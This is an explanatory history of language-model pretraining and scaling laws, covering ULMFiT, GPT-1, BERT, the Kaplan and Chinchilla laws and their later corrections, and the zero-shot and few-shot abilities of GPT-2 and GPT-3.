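In January 2018, Jeremy Howard, of the teaching organization fast.ai, and Sebastian Ruder, then a doctoral student in Ireland, proposed ULMFiT, a method for pretraining one language model on general text and adapting it to any task (*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, 2018). They took the idea from computer vision, where researchers routinely started from a network trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. They wrote that language modelling could be "a counterpart of ImageNet" for text.

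ULMFiT has three stages. An LSTM first learns to predict words in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, which contain 103 million words. It then trains on the same objective with unlabelled text from the target task, such as film reviews. Finally, the developer adds a small classifier and trains the whole network on labelled examples. Earlier attempts at this last step had often destroyed what the network had learned, so Howard and Ruder trained the layers at different learning rates and added them to the training one at a time, starting from the top.

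The method set records on six classification datasets. On IMDB, its error rate was 4.6%, compared with 5.9% for the previous best method. With 100 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels.

The Wikipedia stage mattered most when the target dataset was small. Without it, the error on a set of 5,500 short questions almost doubled, from 5.69% to 10.67%. The error on IMDB rose only from 5.00% to 5.63%, so much of the gain there came from the later stages.

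A month later, *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), by Matthew Peters and colleagues, introduced ELMo. It used two LSTMs, one predicting each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. Researchers could feed the internal states of both into an existing program for a particular task. These states represented "bank" with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans, whereas Bengio's embeddings used the same numbers in both. ELMo improved the best known result on every task Peters and colleagues tried, with up to 20% fewer errors, but each task still needed its own specially designed network.

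### GPT-1

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-1, on 11 June 2018 in *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*, which described the approach as "a combination of two existing ideas: transformers and unsupervised pre-training". Google researchers had published the transformer the year before, and OpenAI's Alec Radford later said he made more progress with it in two weeks than in the previous two years.

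The model, now known as GPT-1, had 117 million parameters, according to Steven Levy's profile of OpenAI, excerpted in Longreads. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes a transformer with 12 layers that could process up to 512 tokens at a time. In the first stage, it learned to predict the next token in BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure stories. Radford and colleagues chose books because they contain long stretches of continuous text. A popular alternative of about the same size had shuffled sentences, so a model could not learn from it how one paragraph leads to another.

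In the second stage, they added one small output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples of a task. They kept next-token prediction as a secondary objective:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{task loss}+0.5\times\text{next-token loss}$$

The tasks came in different forms, but the network could take only a single run of text as input. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers made one text for each possible answer by joining the passage, the question and that answer, with a marker before the answer. They had the network score each text and turned the scores into probabilities. This let them use almost the same network for every task.

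| Dataset | Task | Previous best | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | Choose the right ending for a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 71.2 | 78.6 |
| RACE | Answer school exam questions about a passage | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| QNLI | Decide whether a passage answers a question | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| CoLA | Decide whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
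| SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of a film review | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| RTE | Like SNLI, with only 2,490 examples | 61.7 | 56.0 |

Most of these scores are percentages of correct answers, but CoLA's is a correlation multiplied by 100. In the paper, GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets. Its largest gain over the previous record was on CoLA, which tests single sentences. Among the tasks scored in percentages, it gained most on choosing the ending of a story.

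Pretraining was responsible for most of this. The average score over eight tasks was 74.7, and it fell to 59.9 when Radford and colleagues trained the same transformer on the labelled examples alone. It fell only to 69.1 when they kept the pretraining but replaced the transformer with an LSTM. The LSTM had a single layer, so a better one might have come closer. The secondary objective didn't help on average, since the score without it was 75.0.

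In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever had called it "unrealistic" to expect a model trained on romance and fantasy books to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. GPT-1 was trained on such books, and OpenAI tested it before any fine-tuning by adding the word "very" to the end of a film review and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. This gave about 80% accuracy, well below the 91.8% of the model trained on reviews, so the researchers had been right that the kind of text mattered. But they had underestimated how easily fine-tuning could close the gap, since GPT-1 reached 91.3% after it.

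The other tests without fine-tuning were less successful. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, GPT-1 did worse than a simple program that looks for matching words. But the scores rose steadily during pretraining, and Radford and colleagues hypothesized that the model learns to perform many of these tasks because doing so helps it predict text. Mahoney had made a similar argument about compression in 1999, but now there were some measurements to support it. OpenAI pursued the idea the following year with GPT-2.

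OpenAI also wrote that there was "significant room for improvement" from more computing power and data. It had trained GPT-1 on a few thousand books, using one machine with eight graphics chips for a month, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Expecting improvement was a reasonable extrapolation, because results on the tasks had improved along with language modelling, but OpenAI did not say how much improvement it expected.

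### BERT and the choice of objective

GPT-1 held its records for only four months. In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a transformer from Google that, unlike GPT-1, learned by filling in hidden words in a passage, using the words on both sides. Google then fine-tuned it with one extra output layer, much as OpenAI had done.

On GLUE, a collection of language tests, BERT scored 80.5% and GPT-1 72.8%. On MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 86.7%, 4.6 points more than GPT-1. BERT set new records on eleven tasks in total.

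At the end of 2018, there was good reason to prefer BERT's objective to next-token prediction. A model is better at classifying a text or finding an answer in it when it can see both sides of every word. A next-token predictor can write, but few of the standard tests required any writing. Radford and colleagues had noted that it was "unclear" which objective was best, since language modelling, translation and other objectives each worked best on different tasks. By 2018 it was fairly predictable that pretraining on unlabelled text would become standard, but much less predictable that next-token prediction would be its most important form.

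### Whose idea was it?

ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT all appeared within ten months, but they were not four independent discoveries. ULMFiT, by Howard and Ruder, and GPT-1 both built on Dai and Le's earlier work. The GPT-1 paper cites ULMFiT and ELMo, and the BERT paper cites ELMo and GPT-1. According to Howard, Radford told him in 2018 that reading the ULMFiT paper was a revelation and that he began work on GPT straight away. OpenAI wrote in its post that GPT-1 grew out of the sentiment work and "also extends ULMFiT", which is compatible with Howard's account but gives ULMFiT a smaller role.

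The best candidates for independent discovery are ULMFiT and ELMo, which came out a month apart and used pretrained language models in different ways, though both built on some of the same work from 2015 to 2017. Several groups were trying similar things with modest equipment, so someone would probably have fine-tuned a pretrained transformer within a year or two even if OpenAI had never existed. Google already had the transformer, and Dai and Le's work had also come from there.

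Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the inventors of the LSTM, argues that the pretraining in "generative pre-training" goes much further back, to a system he published in 1991. The system was a stack of recurrent networks. The lowest network learned to predict the next item in a sequence, and passed only the items it failed to predict to the network above. For example, if "u" always follows "q", the upper network never receives that "u". The upper network therefore gets a shorter sequence, in which events that were far apart are closer together, so it can more easily learn how they are connected.

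This was pretraining by next-step prediction, and like Dai and Le's, it was meant to make recurrent networks work on long sequences. In the mid-1990s Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil also trained a network to predict the characters of newspaper articles. This was the slow neural compressor that Mahoney later described. Schmidhuber therefore has a good claim to the principle, but he did not show that a model trained on a general corpus could be adapted to many language tasks, which was the new result of 2018. Neither Dai and Le nor the GPT-1 paper cites the 1991 system, and the GPT-1 paper traces pretraining to work on images from 2006 onwards. If the later researchers came to the idea on their own, that suggests it was not hard to find. But the gap of more than two decades means that having the idea was not enough to know it would succeed.

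In 2025, Howard replied to a comment that no one in the field had expected modern language models. He wrote that he had created ULMFiT because he thought pretraining a model on a large general corpus and then fine-tuning it was the right way to build generally capable language systems. "It wasn't an accident," he added, and said that the idea had largely developed as he planned.

Hindsight bias could distort a recollection like this, but the 2018 paper supports a good part of it. In it, Howard and Ruder called their method universal, compared it to ImageNet and predicted that better language models would improve the results. These claims were specific enough to be proved wrong, and they turned out to be right. Howard and Ruder were more cautious about how widely the method would apply. They tested it only on classification, and wrote that question answering and judging whether one sentence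 follows from another "may require novel ways to pretrain and fine-tune". Five months later, GPT-1 did both with a fairly simple procedure. They also expected developers to adapt the model separately to each task, and didn't mention a model that could take on new tasks from a written request.

Radford, by contrast, remembers underestimating the new model. He told Levy about a late night at the office when he kept saying, "I'm pretty sure it won't be able to do x", and then wrote a quick test and found that it more or less could. Hindsight bias usually makes people think they knew the outcome all along, so a researcher's memory of being wrong is somewhat easier to believe.

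## Scaling laws: predicting the loss, 2017 to 2026

Two years after GPT-1, OpenAI could have quantified the improvement it expected from more compute and data. By then researchers had fitted scaling laws to small models and found that these laws roughly predict the loss of much larger ones. This is the strongest evidence that part of the recipe's success was predictable, although the laws predict a model's loss and not directly its abilities.

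### Power laws

The simplest scaling laws are power laws. For a model with N parameters, a power law has the form

$$L=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, N_c is a constant and the exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls. Multiplying N by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount, wherever one starts. With α = 0.076, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. A loss of 4 nats would fall to 3.8 after one doubling and to 3.6 after the next. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the points lie on a straight line, so anyone with a ruler can extrapolate them.

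The smaller the exponent α, the more parameters it takes to reduce the loss. If α were 0.5, halving the loss would take four times as many parameters. At 0.076, it takes about 9,000 times as many.

Even a perfect predictor of text has some loss, so many researchers add a constant to the formula and use the power law only for the loss above that constant.

### Baidu's learning curves

The first broad measurements came from Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on a small sample of the data, roughly doubled the sample at each step, and looked for the best model size each time. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

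In all four fields, the error fell as a power law once there was enough data. (With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing.) The exponents were about 0.13 for translation and 0.3 for speech and images. For models that predict words, the exponent was only 0.066, so doubling the training text cut the loss by 4.5%.

Hestness and colleagues tried two-layer and four-layer LSTMs and a rather different recurrent design, and all had almost the same exponent. A better design lowered the loss by about the same proportion at every dataset size. Researchers could therefore compare designs on small datasets, using little compute, and expect the relative differences to hold on large ones.

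A reader in 2017 could easily have found these results discouraging for language models, which improved more slowly with data than anything else on the list. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need "significantly more data" to get much better. The trend was predictable, but someone still had to judge that following it was worth the money.

The trend had also been visible for some time. Hestness and colleagues noted that Banko and Brill's 2001 results seemed to follow a power law, and that Dario Amodei and colleagues had found one for speech recognition in 2016. Amodei later advised OpenAI's study of scaling, which cites the Baidu paper by Hestness and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent discoveries. Work from 2019 that fitted a similar formula to both model size and data is a better candidate for an independent discovery. OpenAI's researchers remarked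 that part of that work appeared only after they had finished their own study.

### OpenAI's laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues applied the idea to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They measured how the loss depended on each of model size, data and compute when the other two were plentiful.

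| What limits the model | Exponent | Fall in loss for ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, if spent in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, and later work has mostly agreed with it. The survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds an exponent near 0.05 in nearly all studies that fit a power law without a floor.

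Most details of the network's design hardly affected the loss. A wide transformer with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48. Transformers did outperform LSTMs, which predicted the early tokens of a passage just as well but fell behind on later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed budget. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so

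$$C\approx 6ND$$

where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The same budget can buy a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the text. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore build a model 5.4 times as large and give it only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

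The law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

Months before GPT-3 came out, Kaplan and colleagues predicted that larger models would do better, and their fitted exponents made the prediction specific enough that experiments could disprove it. They acknowledged that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of their proposed scaling laws, which made it hard to tell when the laws could be trusted.

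"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated where its own laws had to fail. If training data grows as slowly with compute as the paper recommended, a shortage of data eventually keeps the loss above the level that the compute law predicts. The paper put this point at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. Less than two years later, Gopher's training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

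### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then repeated the study of compute budgets with larger models and got a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

They analysed the results in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes on each. Models that were too small lacked capacity, and those that were too large used up the budget before training on enough text, so the loss at each budget was lowest at a size in between. Third, they fitted one formula to all the runs.

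The first two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for model size, and the third gave 0.46. Parameters and text should grow about equally fast, so ten times the compute should go to a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. This also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found. If text grows as the square root of compute, their data law implies that the loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or about 0.048, close to the 0.050 in their compute law.

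The fitted formula was

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the floor, an estimate of the text's entropy. The second is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. Putting in the sizes of three real models gives these losses in nats per token:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
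|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

GPT-3's data penalty is four times its size penalty. Gopher has 105 billion more parameters than GPT-3, but its predicted loss is only 0.01 lower because its data penalty is the same. Some of Chinchilla's advantage over GPT-3 comes from using nearly twice the compute. But the formula predicts that a model with 51 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens with GPT-3's compute, would still reach 1.96.

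From the small runs, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it got 67.6% right, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The prediction had come true at the first attempt, although it contradicted the practice of the whole field. However, there was only one pair of large models to compare, and Chinchilla also used a slightly better training algorithm, so the gain isn't entirely due to the new balance of size and data.

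The formula was less reliable than the advice. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the published graphs, fitted them again, and found that the published formula described them badly. The printed exponents were rounded too coarsely, and the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The published confidence interval was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

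Their own fit was

$$L=1.82+\frac{482.0}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085.4}{D^{0.366}}$$

The refitted formula gives a loss of about 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap shrinks by almost half. The estimated lowest achievable loss rises from 1.69 to 1.82, which shows how poorly such fits estimate it. DeepMind's third method had implied that the best use of a compute budget was about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted version gives about 20, which agrees with the first two methods and with the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

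*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may therefore prefer a smaller model trained on far more text than the rule recommends.

### Why the advice of 2020 was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Trainers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule, of about 130 billion tokens, for nearly all their models. When they read off the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to end there. This made training on less text look less effective than it was.

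Porian and colleagues tested this plausible explanation and found that it accounted for little of the error. They first reproduced the error using settings close to OpenAI's on a collection of web text, and found that the best model size grew as C^0.84. OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88, which a correction for batch size had reduced to 0.73. They then fixed one problem at a time.

Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained, but up to about 90% in the smallest. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.

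The second problem was the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. OpenAI's warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have finished training before that point, so completing the warm-up meant training them on too much text. Making the warm-up proportional to the model's size lowered the exponent to 0.60.

Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run, but doing so changed the exponent only to 0.57. The rest of the gap came from settings that suited large models better than small ones, chiefly the batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each update. With OpenAI's batches of half a million tokens, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. After tuning these settings for each model size, Porian and colleagues got 0.50, even with a constant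 learning rate.

All three mistakes affected the smallest models most. Errors at one end of the data gave the fitted line the wrong slope, so its predictions got worse the further it was extrapolated. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the labs that followed their advice built models at least a hundred times as large.

The compute law held up much better than the advice on model size, because for a given amount of compute, the loss changes little near the best size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A forecaster could therefore be quite wrong about the best size and still predict the loss closely.

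### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an impressive use of a scaling law. Training GPT-4 was too expensive to repeat, so its developers wanted to know in advance what loss to expect. They trained much smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at its partial results, they predicted its final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

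The GPT-4 Technical Report gives no figure for the error in its forecast, but its graph shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the predicted line, even though the forecast extrapolated by a factor of 10,000. OpenAI published the forecast only after the result was known, so outsiders can't check its date as they could for Kaplan's paper. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and compute secret.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems in the HumanEval set, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group shown in the report and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Some other abilities remained hard to predict. On one test where larger models had been doing worse, GPT-4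 reversed the trend.

### Could theory have given the exponents?

Theorists had predicted the shape of these curves decades earlier, but not how slowly the loss would fall. Several results from learning theory and statistical physics imply that error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Baidu's exponent for word prediction was 0.066. Halving the loss takes four times as much text at an exponent of 0.5, and nearly 40,000 times as much at 0.066.

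Part of the difference comes from the floor. A power law fitted to the total loss looks flatter than one fitted only to the loss above the floor, because the floor stays constant. Fits with a separate term for the floor give data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, closer to 0.5 but still below it.

Attempts to explain the measured values followed the experiments, according to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021). The most specific so far is a 2026 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues, which lists several earlier ones. In 2020, Sharma and Kaplan linked the exponent to the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Marcus Hutter, the founder of the compression prize, derived exponents in 2021 for a learner that only stores what it has seen. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge, a few very common and most rare. Since such different mechanisms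 can all produce a power law, the shape alone is weak evidence for any of them. A better test is to calculate the exponent from the text and compare it with the loss of real models.

Cagnetta and colleagues did this for the case where only the amount of text limits the model. Their derivation starts from the fact that words in a text are related even at a distance. If "umbrella" occurs, "rain" is more likely than usual ten tokens later, and slightly more likely a hundred tokens later. For each distance n, they compared how often every pair of tokens occurs n places apart with how often it would occur by chance. The strength of the relation fades roughly as

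$$\text{correlation at distance }n\;\propto\;n^{-\beta}$$

A model has to detect these relations in a finite sample. With D tokens of text, random variation in the counts is about as large as 1/√D, and it hides any correlation weaker than that. Setting n^−β equal to D^−1/2 gives the greatest distance at which the model can still learn anything from pairs of tokens:

$$n^{*}\;\propto\;D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

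More training text therefore lets the model use a longer context. The paper calculates how much this helps using the version of Hilberg's conjecture in which uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the context grows, with the uncertainty above that floor shrinking as n^−γ for a context of n tokens.

Finally, they assumed that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within the distance n*, so that nearly all its remaining excess loss comes from the context it can't yet use. The excess is then (n*)^−γ, and substituting the expression for n* gives

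$$L-L_{\infty}\;\propto\;D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where L_∞ is the floor. The data exponent is thus γ/(2β), and there is nothing left to adjust to make it fit the losses of models trained on different amounts of text.

They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185. Ten times as much text extends the useful context by a factor of 3.7 and cuts the excess loss by about 35%. On WikiText, the Wikipedia articles that Howard and Ruder used for ULMFiT, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.141.

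Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates. They also measured how well the models predicted with different lengths of context, such as 5 or 20 tokens. The curves for different context lengths differ a good deal, but they nearly coincided when rescaled with the measured β and γ, which is stronger support than the match of a single number.

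The theory has only been tested on a small scale. In these experiments the useful context was a few tens of tokens (a few sentences), while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can accept more than 100,000 at a time. On WikiText the correlations fade at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the first rate. The uncertainty in β for WikiText is also large, at ±0.16. The researchers expect the assumption of quick learning to fail for simpler methods, such as counting word sequences. The theory doesn't cover the exponents for model size or compute.

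It came nine years after Baidu's measurements, so it explains a trend that was already known. Some of the ingredients were available earlier. Counting pairs of words gives β, and in 2016 Takahira and colleagues had used compression programs to estimate γ at 0.23. But nobody had connected the two, and without training large networks, researchers would have had little reason to believe that these networks learn so quickly within their useful context.

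### Forecasting single runs

A scaling law describes a series of well-tuned runs, but anyone paying for a single run also wants to know how it will end and whether it is worth continuing. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues tested how well a run's outcome can be predicted, using TEA LEAVES, a benchmark they built from 682 real training runs. A forecaster sees the first fifth of a run's curve, its settings, a description and parts of the code, and has to predict the rest of the curve.

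They scored each forecaster against a baseline that assumes the curve will stay at its last known value. A skill of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a skill of 1 means a perfect forecast. A skill of 0.66 means the typical error was about a third as large as the baseline's.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 11 language models tested, scored 0.66 on predicting the loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning. A program that only continued the curve, with no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. The first fifth of a smooth loss curve therefore contains most of the information needed to predict the rest. This task is easier than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which used no data from the run being predicted.

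Knowledge of how training works helps predict the final loss when the early loss curve doesn't reveal it. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first fifth of training, the only part of the loss curve shown. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both correctly picked the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run with the lower loss at that point was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the actual increase was 0.116.

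Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because its curves show reward, which fluctuates much more than loss. Claude Opus 5 had the best skill score on these curves, 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best program that only continues the curve. Forecasts were also poor for runs that members of the public had posted online, often with few measurements. The best skill score on those runs was 0.31.

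No method gave a reliable warning of failure. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar runs that didn't. At 2% of the planned training before a failure, the best language models rated the failing run riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. At 10% before, they did so only 61 to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures.

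## GPT-2 and GPT-3: abilities that were not trained for

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but its abilities were harder to predict. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do some translation and arithmetic, although nobody had trained them specifically for either. Their developers expected such abilities to appear but did not forecast which ones, or at what model size.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes it as a transformer much like GPT-1, but with about 13 times as many parameters (1.5 billion) and twice the context length (1,024 tokens). OpenAI also trained three smaller versions for comparison.

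The GPT-1 paper had already suggested that a model learns to perform tasks because doing so helps it predict text, and Radford and colleagues now gave a fuller argument. A translation program estimates the probability of an output given an input. A program that does many different tasks also has to know which one is wanted, so it must estimate

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\ \text{task})$$

The task, the input and the output can all be written as ordinary text, such as the words "translate to French" followed by an English sentence and its French translation. If a corpus contains such passages, the loss on the French words is part of the total loss, so a model with the lowest possible total loss must also predict those words as well as possible.

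Like the earlier argument from compression, this one strictly applies only to a perfect predictor. Radford and colleagues accepted that the problem was whether training would get close enough to perfect prediction. In preliminary experiments with simplified data, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit training. Their "speculation" was that a model with enough capacity would learn tasks demonstrated in ordinary text "in order to better predict them".

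They chose the training data with this in mind, looking for text that demonstrated as many tasks as possible rather than using only books or news. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. The resulting dataset, WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. It contains many incidental examples of translation, such as a remark that "perfume" sounds better in French, as "parfum". The paper presents the hypothesis and the results together, so we can't tell from its date which came first, but the 2018 paper and the design of WebText both suggest that the hypothesis did.

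Radford and colleagues then tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning without any further training on the task.

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what an ambiguous word refers to (Winograd schemas) | 70.7% | 63.7% (previous record) |
| Supply the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | 59.2% (previous record) |
| Answer questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | 89 (people) |
| Summarize a news article | 21.4 | 21.0 (three random sentences from the article) |
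| Translate French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 (best system trained without paired translations) |
| Answer factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 30–50% (systems that search documents) |

GPT-2's strongest results were on tasks close to plain prediction. It set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. However, it often used crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

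The summaries were poor, but the way Radford and colleagues obtained them turned out to matter more than their quality. They ended the article with "TL;DR:", which people on the internet write before a short summary, and let the model continue. Without this hint, the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, which showed that a few characters of text could specify the task.

GPT-2's ability to translate surprised its developers. They had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText, and a later check found only 10 megabytes of French, about a five-hundredth of what researchers normally used to train translation systems without paired texts. The team was hoping to find untrained abilities, but there is good evidence that it didn't expect this one, because the paper records the surprise and the reason for it.

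Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" in practice, but it improved with model size. On factual questions, the smallest model did no better than the 1% scored by a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that performance on such tasks should rise "with more compute and data". This prediction soon came true, but it didn't specify scores or a model size.

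### GPT-3

In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They wanted to remove the need for fine-tuning, which usually takes thousands of labelled examples for each new task. A person can often do a new task after seeing only an instruction and an example or two. GPT-2 had shown that a prompt could replace fine-tuning, but the results were far worse than with fine-tuning.

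They were optimistic because of the scaling work of Kaplan and colleagues. If loss fell smoothly with size, and loss was related to performance on many tasks, then it was "plausible" that the ability to pick up a task from a prompt would improve strongly too. They tested this with a model of 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and seven smaller ones, the smallest with 125 million. They trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages. The design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. GPT-3 was therefore an informed bet of the kind described in the first section, because the trend in loss had been measured but everything else was a plausible guess.

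Brown and colleagues call the ability they were testing in-context learning. In the few-shot version, the prompt contains typically 10 to 100 solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. Its weights don't change. One of their tasks was to recover a word after its letters had been rotated. A short prompt for it could look like this:

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
denergar = gardener
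ngmorni =
```

The right continuation is "morning". Given only an instruction, GPT-3 solved under 4% of such puzzles. With one example in the prompt it solved 22%, and with 100 examples it solved 38%. Rotated words are unlikely to be common on web pages, so the improvement is fairly strong evidence that the model used the examples to work out what to do. Brown and colleagues used the word "learning" whether the model was picking up a new task from the prompt or only recognizing one it had met in training.

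GPT-3 did impressively well on some tests. It scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, where the previous record was 68.0%, and 71.2% on TriviaQA's quiz questions, matching or beating the best fine-tuned systems in the comparison. On CoQA it scored 85, close to the human level of 89. About 80 people who were asked to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

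GPT-3 did poorly on other tasks. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and models of every size almost always failed to reverse the letters of a word.

Arithmetic was the clearest case of an ability that appeared suddenly. The questions were in plain English (for example, "What is 48 plus 76?"), and only exact answers counted as correct. The next table gives few-shot scores in per cent. SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language tests.

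| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 7.0 | 50.2 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 16.3 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 26.5 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 32.1 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 42.3 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 51.6 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 57.5 | 66.9 |
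| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 71.2 | 73.2 |

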